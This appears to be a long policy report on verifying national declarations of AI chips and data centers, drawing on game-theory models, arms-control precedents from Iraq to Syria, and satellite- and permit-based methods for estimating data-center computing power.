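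A state might attack a rival that has no secret AI project because it cannot be sure that none exists. Suppose such a project would do the state 10 units of harm, and a strike to stop it would do the state 2. Striking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the project exists is above 20%. At 25%, three out of four such strikes would hit a country that had no project. If a declaration lowered the estimate to 10%, a strike would no longer be worthwhile, so an honest rival would benefit from inspections that it might otherwise resent.

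The two models support opposite policies because they rest on different assumptions about the stronger side. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state has no reason to attack a rival it can see isn't arming. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist attacks because its rival is unarmed, and it can't credibly promise not to. Which model fits AI depends on whether a government would leave its rival alone or take advantage of it after learning how far behind the rival was.

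### Too little transparency, or too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) combines the two problems in one model. State B can arm and state A wants to stop it. They can make a deal in which B doesn't arm, A gives B a better settlement of their disputes in return, and B accepts a chosen level of monitoring. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also give A information that would help it in a war or an arms race. In this model, monitors can miss a violation but never report a false one.

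B complies if cheating is risky enough. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, their condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × W − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects the attempt if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save under the deal by avoiding the costs of arming and fighting, and is the most that A could offer B as a reward. W is how much better off B would be with the new arms than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Since success immediately becomes known in the model, the expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered.

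With λ = 0.1, S = 3, k = 0.2 and W = 10, A needs at least a 19% chance of detecting cheating in each period. If W doubles to 20 and nothing else changes, A needs at least 56%. A treaty that bans all advanced training would therefore need closer monitoring than one that allows much of it, because a cheat gains more when nobody else is doing advanced training.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If A learns so much that it would do better by attacking, or by starting an arms race from a stronger position, it will break the deal, so B will refuse to open up that far. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that satisfies A is no more than the most that B can safely allow. If A needs a 40% chance of detection and B can safely allow only 30%, no agreement will work, even though both sides would be better off with one. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states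 that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

In the model, if monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting it would be to cheat, because B can allow more monitoring. Fear of cheating therefore can't explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that the other information monitoring exposes prevents agreements, and they support this with cases from Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War.

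They expect the problem to be worse when the restricted activity is small, quick, possible at many sites, or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and when the same sites hold other secrets. For example, inspectors could verify a ban on producing nuclear material by inspecting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to verify a ban on turning existing material into weapons.

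Counting AI chips resembles the first kind of ban, because large data centers are few and conspicuous, and private companies own many of them. Checking what the chips are doing resembles the second, because training can look like ordinary customer service and the same machines hold model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies the dilemma states face when they want to limit military competition in a technology without losing its civilian benefits. AI chips are an extreme case, since a chip can switch between civilian and military use without being moved.

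On this theory, states should find it easier to agree on a declaration of installed capacity than on one that covers use. But a declaration of capacity alone provides less assurance, and may not be enough for a deal if the temptation to misuse declared chips is strong.

The model assumes that success becomes visible, which is doubtful for AI. A state may have to reveal a new missile to benefit from it, but it could use a secret AI system for months to improve its software or its spying. If success stays hidden, the λ on the left side of the condition disappears, and A needs better monitoring. In the example with W = 10, the required chance of detection rises from 19% to 30%.

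### Does open research remove the motive to race?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make public not only a list of chips but nearly all AI research. The group argues that a company's main advantage over competitors is its secret algorithms, so it has a strong incentive to keep finding new ones. If competitors could see every new algorithm immediately, a company would gain little by racing to discover it.

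The group's example is research into AI systems whose reasoning people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps keep AI safe, but each company has a reason to work on unreadable systems in case a competitor builds them first. Under full openness, each company could see that the others weren't working on them, and any advantage from that work would immediately go to everyone.

The plan separates research data centers, where companies run experiments and train models, from those that only serve finished models. A database inside each research site would hold the code, instructions and written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request this material, but everything leaving the site would have to pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second. Weights would stay in a separate database that nobody could read directly. The limit would slow the theft of a model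 but do little to slow the spread of methods, because a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days to leave even if they filled the whole channel, while 50 megabytes of code would take less than a minute.

The AI Futures Project compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a secure area, and only model weights, the researchers themselves and reports approved by both the US and China can leave. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors have to stay inside and can't send information out. A fourth option is for the two countries to ban large-scale AI research, which they could enforce through chip declarations and physical inspections. There would then be no new algorithms to leak.

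The group estimates what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each of the first three arrangements. The last two columns of the table show how that leakage might affect a hidden project. They are calculated on the assumption that better methods let declared projects get three times as much from each chip after a year, and that a hidden project makes no discoveries of its own. In the calculation, G starts at 2 and rises in proportion to the hidden chips' output, while L stays at 3.

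| Arrangement | Estimated share leaked | Output per hidden chip after a year | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.1 times | 0.58 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.7 times | 0.53 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.2 times | 0.44 |

Without any leaks, p would have to exceed 0.40. Total transparency therefore raises the required chance of detection by 18 percentage points in this example, and algorithmic security raises it by 4. The group calls its estimates very rough and says its members aren't security experts. The group would also limit how fast companies discover new algorithms, which would shrink all three effects. If methods improved by a factor of 1.5 in a year instead of 3, total transparency would raise the requirement only to 0.47.

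The last column applies only if the owner cares about what the hidden chips can do in absolute terms. If the owner cares about its position relative to the declared projects, hiding becomes less valuable over time under all three arrangements. After a year, the declared projects get three times as much from each chip as they did at the start. Under total transparency, a hidden project gets 2.1 times as much, so its strength relative to the declared projects falls to 70% of what it was. Under algorithmic security, it falls to 39%.

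Openness would probably make cheating inside declared data centers easier to detect. A cheat can try to predict what a few overworked auditors will check, but not what thousands of outsiders will find in public logs. Openness would not directly expose undeclared sites. The AI Futures Project recommends more openness even though it accepts that this would help covert projects, because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than hidden chips. Its main argument for openness is that officials would no longer have to rely on the companies they regulate for technical advice.

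The group sees two drawbacks besides the leaks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't keep the results private. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would also probably oppose the plan.

Companies with the same algorithms can still gain an advantage from data, customers and chips. Open research would therefore weaken the incentive to hide methods but might strengthen the incentive to hide computing capacity. Plan A relies on tracking chips to prevent companies from hiding capacity, so openness can't substitute for finding the chips.

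### Sharing internal models

A narrower proposal, internal model transparency, would require companies to share their models instead of their research. Once a company began using a new model internally, it would have to let researchers at competing companies use the model too.

The aim is to make automating AI research less profitable. Suppose Anthropic has the best model for writing code and Google DeepMind has the best data for scientific research. Anthropic could use its model to build a better scientific AI than DeepMind's. If DeepMind had access to the same model, it could combine that model with its own data and build the better scientific AI instead. Each company would then have less reason to spend heavily on coding models for AI research and more reason to leave that to others. Companies seem to value this kind of access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API in August 2025,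 after OpenAI employees used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's release.

A rule that requires companies to share their models might discourage them from developing new ones. Suppose a model costs 10 to develop and is worth 15 to a company if it alone can use it, but only 6 if it has to share it. The company would gain 5 without the rule but lose 4 with it, so it wouldn't develop the model under the rule.

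The rule weakens the incentive to race openly, but it also creates an incentive to race in secret. If the company developed the model without telling anyone, it would gain 5 as long as nobody found out, and more if the rule had slowed its competitors. It could run the model on undeclared chips, or claim that it was still only testing the model.

Supporters argue that the rule would be easy to verify, even between the United States and China, because each side would only have to check that it could use the models available to the other side's researchers. This is true of models that both sides know about, but to show that a company isn't withholding a better one, an inspector would need to know what all its chips were doing. Compute declarations face the same problem.

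The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Lagging companies would catch up, which could speed up AI development at first and make a later slowdown harder to agree on. A company might weaken the version of its model that it gives competitors, or charge them an absurd price. Coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would keep improving them anyway.

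### Do published sites become targets?

A list of data centers could also help an attacker. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter rivals from seizing control of AI by threatening to sabotage their projects and, if necessary, to attack their data centers. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to keep some of its capacity off any list. Coe and Vaynman include the same danger in their model, where inspectors may recruit informants or collect information for a limited strike.

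The danger a declaration adds depends on what an attacker already knows. Analysts already use satellite images to find sites that use as much power as a city, so declaring the address of such a site may reveal nothing new. Details of its power supply, cooling and network connections would be more useful to a saboteur. Inspectors need some of these details to estimate how much computing the site does, but the public doesn't. A declaration reveals most about smaller or disguised sites, which a state may have built to survive an attack.

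A regulator can reduce the risk of attack by publishing national totals and keeping addresses confidential. Two rival states can't do this with each other, because the recipient of the declaration is also the likely attacker. They might exchange addresses but keep technical details inside monitoring devices, or each might accept the exposure because the other is equally exposed. The second approach works only if both have similar amounts to lose. A state with five large sites risks more by listing them than a state with two hundred does.

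### What decides the direction

Disclosure reduces the incentive to hide chips if the increase in the chance of detection outweighs any increase in the value of hidden chips. In the first example, where p was 0.3, G was 2 and L was 3, the owner gained 0.5 on average by hiding. If disclosure raises p to 0.4, hiding becomes less attractive unless G also rises to at least 2.83. A 42% increase in the value of hidden chips would therefore cancel a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection.

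For a company reporting confidentially to its own government, the incentives probably favor disclosure. The regulator can enter the buildings, protect employees who report violations and impose a large fine, and it has no reason to attack the data center. The main danger is that the same declaration will be used to enforce a strict cap, because a cap makes hidden chips worth more. Starting with disclosure and adding limits later would give the regulator time to improve detection.

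Disclosure between rival states could strengthen or weaken the incentive to hide capacity. The effect depends on whether each side expects the other to exploit what it learns, and on whether the agreement leaves a hidden project far behind or lets it catch up with competitors who have stopped.

Nobody has measured how much a secret cluster of a given size would be worth while others obeyed a limit, how much a declaration would help a rival attack or outcompete the state that made it, or how owners' willingness to hide chips changes when a duty to declare begins. The leak estimates for Plan A are informed guesses. The chance of detecting an undeclared data center is easier to study, because researchers can test their methods on known sites.

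## What arms control declarations achieved

For decades, treaties have required states to declare nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles, and some of those states had strong reasons to cheat. These treaties are the nearest thing to a real test of whether disclosure reduces the incentive to hide capacity. Declarations led to the destruction of very large arsenals, but several governments gave up part of a program and hid the rest. Inspectors at declared sites seldom found the hidden part without help, and it often emerged only after a change of government.

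### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. In the 1980s the inspectors visited Iraq's declared research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for weapons at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

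The program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq left it out of its first postwar declaration too. On 28 June, inspectors following an intelligence tip photographed trucks carrying away the giant magnets Iraq used for enrichment. Nine days later, Iraq declared the program.

Inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons program by comparing its imports of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, with the amount it could account for. Foreign suppliers told them that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, but Iraq could account for only about 22. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who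 had run the weapons programs, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missiles.

Iraq destroyed many undeclared weapons in secret in 1991 and kept few records. It later had little left to hide but couldn't prove it, because inspectors couldn't tell from the records whether a missing weapon had been destroyed or hidden. The United States and Britain cited the missing weapons when they invaded in 2003. American investigators then found no stockpile, only scattered munitions from before 1991.

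The IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. Besides nuclear material, states that accept it must declare related facilities and activities, including factories that make centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting, and can take dust samples. A state with a secret enrichment plant therefore has to falsify several entries that inspectors can compare. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. North Korea never accepted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

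### North Korea's plutonium

In spring 1992 North Korea left a suspected plutonium plant off a list of its nuclear facilities, although American satellites had already spotted the building, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). North Korea's leaders promised access, and on 4 May the country gave the IAEA a formal initial report. Inspectors then took samples at the plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The country said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams.

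Plutonium and the liquid waste from the same batch of fuel should have matching compositions. IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes a mismatch between the two, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. Laboratories can also date the separation. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so after *t* years the share of plutonium-241 that has decayed is

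1 − 2^(−*t*/14.3).

This is about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. Samples from a single campaign in 1990 should all have shown about 9% in 1992, but the IAEA's analyses pointed to several campaigns.

The analyses couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that probably held more waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors had detected the omission within months of the declaration, but thirty years later IAEA (2022) reported that the agency still couldn't verify whether the declaration was correct and complete. North Korea had not let the agency into the country since April 2009, according to a passage quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

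The confrontation may have made North Korea less willing to disclose anything again. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, told NK News that the government probably has "residual angst" from being caught and is unlikely to invite inspectors back except as part of a larger deal. A milder response might not have worked either, but inspectors need some way to treat discrepancies as possible mistakes. The IAEA said during the dispute that many errors occur in states' reports.

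North Korea also reopened plants that it had closed. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA seals and cameras. IAEA (2002) reported that North Korea had disabled the seals and cameras. North Korea restarted the reactor within months and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Because of the seals, other governments knew immediately that the freeze was over, but none prevented the restart.

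### South Africa's logbooks

South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It had to declare its nuclear material but not its former weapons, so it melted the weapons' uranium into ingots and declared the ingots. The large stock of weapons-grade uranium made inspectors suspicious. President de Klerk disclosed the program to parliament on 24 March 1993, according to South African History Online.

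A team from the IAEA had been trying since December 1991 to establish whether the list was complete. It had to work out how much enriched uranium South Africa's plant could ever have produced. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product rich in uranium-235 and a waste stream poor in it, and none of the uranium-235 disappears. The amount of product is therefore

product = feed × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*),

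where *f*, *w* and *p* are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, waste and product. Suppose a plant turned 109 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into 90% enriched uranium. If the waste contained 0.35%, the plant made about 440 kilograms. If it contained 0.30%, the plant made about 500. The difference is slightly more than South Africa put into one bomb.

To check South Africa's declaration, inspectors needed detailed records of the enrichment plant's waste as well as its product. South Africa had destroyed the weapons program's papers, but the plant had kept 15 years of operating records, against its own rules. A speaker in an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, says that without these records nobody could have judged whether the declaration was complete. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA could conclude by September 1993 that the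 amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, although work on low enriched uranium continued.

Checking South Africa's nuclear declaration took nearly two years, even though the country wanted inspectors to believe it. No outside body verified that South Africa had dismantled its chemical and biological weapons programs.

### Chemical weapons in Libya and Syria

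The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each new member 30 days to declare its weapons and production plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then verifies their destruction. In July 2023, members finished destroying every stockpile they had declared, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). This success depended on members' declarations, two of which turned out to be false.

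Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, but it hid several hundred munitions filled with mustard. Inspectors learned of them only in 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi and the new government declared them.

Until 2013, Syria denied having chemical weapons, including to a UN committee. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped destroy them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared.

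The OPCW's experts soon found gaps in Syria's list, and they have reported 26 unresolved issues since 2014. According to OPCW (2024), samples they took at two declared sites between 2020 and 2023 contained unexpected chemicals. The experts asked Syria for a scientifically plausible explanation. Government forces also kept using chemical weapons, which "can only be used if they are possessed," as the OPCW's then director-general said in Arias (2024), *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*.

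The evidence proved that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but inspectors couldn't tell from it where to look. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest. Syria didn't, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights. The search made little progress until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

Syria's new authorities gave inspectors access to sites and archives and let them interview former weapons experts. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) compares 26 declared locations with more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might have to be declared. If the other suspected locations were similar, about 20 in total might have to be declared, but this estimate may be too high because inspectors probably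 visited the most likely ones first. In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria's declaration, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

In June, Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration. In November, the OPCW's new head told member states that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* points out that the bombs were empty, and 19 of the 26 issues remained open in September.

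Syria's declaration was still useful because it led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war and gave inspectors claims to test. Defence24 argues that it also reduced international pressure on Syria while part of the program stayed hidden. A state that intends to cheat can do better by declaring part of its program than by declaring nothing.

### Closed plants and old weapons

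The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a closed plant as one that could reopen. A member must declare its chemical weapons plants, even those it last used in 1946, and state how much each could make in a year. It has 90 days to close a working plant and ten years to destroy it. Closing a plant involves disconnecting the equipment and letting inspectors seal and monitor the plant. The OPCW can let a member convert a plant to civilian use, but inspectors keep a right of access for ten years afterward.

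The rules are looser for weapons made before 1925, and for those made between 1925 and 1946 that are too decayed to use. Members have to declare these "old" weapons, and have 180 days to report any they discover later. They can leave out weapons that they buried before 1977 and never dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985. The drafters accepted incomplete declarations where a full search would have cost far more than it was worth. A state that abandoned weapons in another country has to pay to destroy them, as Japan has been doing in China.

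### Missiles that both sides could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make it politically possible. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited to check the numbers. By June 1991 the two countries had burned, crushed, exploded or launched 2,692 missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. The owner could first remove the guidance system and the nuclear device, so inspectors verified that the missiles were destroyed, but the nuclear devices, their most dangerous part, went back into storage.

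The Soviet list left out SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to its allies. East Germany revealed in 1990, after its communist government fell, that it had some. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Inspectors could have checked every Soviet site on the list without finding them.

The START treaties on long-range weapons made data exchange routine. Under the last of them, New START, the two sides exchanged figures twice a year, gave each missile a unique identifier and notified each other of movements. The treaty capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700. It also capped the total number of launchers and bombers at 800, whether deployed or not, so a state couldn't escape the limits by calling a launcher inactive.

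Under New START, US and Russian inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to each other's bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, they could choose one missile and count its warheads. If 5% of missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten checks would have had a 40% chance of catching at least one, and fifty checks over five years a 92% chance. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests similar commitments for AI. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

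### Declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons program. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

Since 1987, members have exchanged annual forms about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet forms did not disclose the program. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed it, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Only about half the members submit forms in a typical year, and nobody has the authority to check them. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The forms can reassure states that already trust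 each other, but they also gave the Soviet Union another way to hide its program.

### How the omissions came out

The table gives the approximate time from each declaration, or from the start of the duty not to have the weapons, to the evidence that exposed the omission.

| Case | What first exposed the omission | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | War, followed by intelligence-led inspections | About 10 years |
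| Iraq, biological weapons | Suppliers' sales records | 4 years |
| North Korea, plutonium | Laboratory analysis at a declared site | Months |
| Libya, mustard munitions | Change of government | 7 years |
| Syria, munitions and sites | Early doubts from inspectors, then a change of government | 12 years to find the munitions |
| Soviet Union, SS-23 missiles | Change of government in East Germany | 2 years |
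| Soviet Union, biological weapons | A defector | 14 years |

The table can't show how often inspectors miss something, because it includes only omissions that were eventually found. It may also exaggerate the value of defectors and revolutions in exposing hidden stocks, since stocks in stable states with loyal officials are the most likely to stay hidden.

Changes of government offer a slightly fairer sample, because new rulers may open the archives whether or not anyone suspected their predecessors. Three governments that had declared chemical weapons later fell to an uprising or invasion. Libya and Syria had concealed weapons, while Iraq had no hidden stockpile by 2003. With only three cases, the true rate of concealment could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%, and all three governments were dictatorships. Still, these cases suggest that inspectors' failure to disprove a declaration is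 weak evidence that it is complete.

### What carries over to AI chips

The case of Iraq's growth medium is the closest precedent for checking an inventory of chips against manufacturers' sales. Iraq's account was false, but its suppliers had no reason to support it, and the gap was far too large for ordinary use to explain. South Africa's logbooks suggest the inexpensive precaution of requiring data centers to preserve operating and disposal records before any treaty exists, because inspectors can't reconstruct a history from deleted records.

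Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites, and how an agreement grants that right affects whether anyone uses it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, even during the years when the OPCW openly doubted Syria's declaration. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The IAEA regularly makes short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol because they don't imply guilt. An agreement on AI chips would do better to include a yearly quota of such visits than to save them for a crisis.

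A data center that has switched off its chips could be treated in much the same way as a closed chemical plant, although it could restart much faster. States would need to monitor it and agree in advance on what happens if somebody breaks the seals. The INF Treaty also offers a lesson for destroying chips, which is that inspectors who watch a server being crushed need to know whether the chips are still in it.

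### What does not carry over

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can often learn what happened at a site years earlier. North Korea's waste contradicted its account of its nuclear work in 1990, and in 2025 the OPCW found traces of a chemical warfare agent in decayed barrels buried in Syria. Computing leaves no radiation or chemical residue, so once an owner has removed the chips and wiped the logs, samples from the site can't show what the chips were used for. Inspectors of AI chips therefore depend much more on evidence collected while the chips are running.

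Another difference is that AI chips have many civilian uses. Few people have an innocent reason to own sarin or weapon-grade uranium, so finding either is nearly proof of a violation. Chlorine is a better comparison because it has ordinary uses everywhere, and Syria also used it as a weapon. The OPCW's council could ask Syria to declare only the chlorine it didn't intend for permitted purposes, and an inspector can't measure intentions. An undeclared rack of AI chips would raise the same difficulty unless the agreement required owners to declare every large cluster, whatever its purpose.

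Chips also lose value much faster than weapons material. If new chips double in speed every two years, a chip hidden for as long as Libya's munitions would be about 9% as fast as a new one, and a chip hidden for as long as Syria's bombs about 1%. This supports Plan A's tolerance for some hidden chips. But the owner could do the most valuable work in the first year or two. If inspectors took as long to find a hidden data center as they took to find most of the omissions in the table, they would reach it long after it had trained its models.

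## Finding data centers that nobody declared

Inspectors usually learned of hidden weapons programs years late, and often only because a defector or a new government told them. Large data centers should be easier to find, because each one needs as much power as a heavy industrial plant and has to get rid of the heat. Researchers with no inspection rights have already found many. Their success depends mostly on the size of the site, so outsiders can check a rule about large clusters much more easily than a rule about small ones.

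### Counting the world's chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders know about who owns AI chips and where they are. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owned them, but it had found the buildings for only about 3 million (15%).

Koopmanschap and Barten count "chips", but their figures are probably in H100-equivalents. Their figure for China, 1.12 million, is close to the figure of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents that the newsletter post *Weekly*, relaying New York Times figures, gives for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million H100-equivalents for the world's major technology companies at the same date. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters to an inspector, because one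 of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents but is still one object to find.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the public total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but states that most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, and it leaves out smaller manufacturers. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of the total, far less than the likely error, so nobody could discover one by subtracting the known chips from the total.

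Most of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI couldn't assign to a named company probably aren't hidden either. Apart from those attributed to China, they belong to owners that Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls "Other", such as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

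Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, since American companies have data centers in many countries. Customs records help a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but these figures don't show which buildings the chips are in.

Epoch AI has found many more buildings since Koopmanschap and Barten took their figure. Its *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A late November version of the database lists 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is typical of the largest sites, that is about 15 million H100-equivalents.

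If the 15 million chips located so far are 46% of the total, about 18 million remain unlocated, compared with 17 million when coverage was 15%. Epoch AI has found many more chips, but companies have been installing them about as fast. The confidence interval for the number unlocated runs from 4 million to 35 million. Most of the unlocated chips are in places that Epoch AI hasn't yet studied, and their owners may not have tried to hide them.

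### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI usually begins its search for a data center with a tip from a company announcement, a news story, another database or social media. The tip may name only a county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they knew of in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. For example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

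Cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits provide details that a photograph can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, the power of each, the owner's name and even the building plans.

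To estimate the computing power, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then works backward:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / allowance for other heat.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

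Researchers can estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing the power for computing equipment by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. A site with 100 megawatts for this equipment could run about 69,000 H100s. Researchers often have to guess the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months before the site opened, and a wrong guess changes the estimate substantially.

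Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a site with 100,000 H100s, that means an estimate between roughly 71,000 and 140,000 chips. An outsider could thus show that a site declared as a warehouse is a large data center, but not that an owner had declared only 80,000 of its 100,000 chips.

Some errors are larger. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Images also show a site's capacity rather than its actual use. Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. It sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether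 a site has started operating.

The method can work abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. But Huawei had disclosed information about this site, so the estimate is weak evidence that the method works on sites a government wants to keep secret.

### How the signs fade with size

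Koopmanschap and Barten examined how sites of different sizes would look from outside. The table combines their findings with those of Epoch AI and of Scher and colleagues.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Cooling plant | Steady power draw | Building | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Long rows of large units | 100–150 MW, with power lines visible from space | Large building or campus, usually with its own substation | Yes, unless hidden, and hiding it is difficult |
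| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 10 MW, like a factory or cryptocurrency mine | About 2,000 square meters, small for so much cooling | Mostly, unless hidden |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | About 1 MW, like a large hospital or cold store | Small or mid-size commercial building | Seldom |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 100 kW, like many ordinary businesses | A 12-meter container | Not from its appearance |

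A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is recognizable because its cooling equipment is large for the size of the building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building stands out.

A site with a tenth as many chips looks much more ordinary. An analyst would look for central chillers, which about 3% of American commercial buildings have, so a region with 100,000 commercial buildings would have about 3,000 to check. For a site of 100 H100-equivalents, the analyst would look for packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of buildings have, so there would be 43,000 candidates.

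The power and cooling equipment at a site depends on how many megawatts it uses, so the limits in the table change as chips become more efficient. Huawei's Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 946 megawatts, needs about 0.85. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Huawei's mix of chips and 11,800 with Colossus 2's. A country with less efficient chips is therefore easier to watch, and each new generation of chips lets an owner fit more computing power into an equally visible site.

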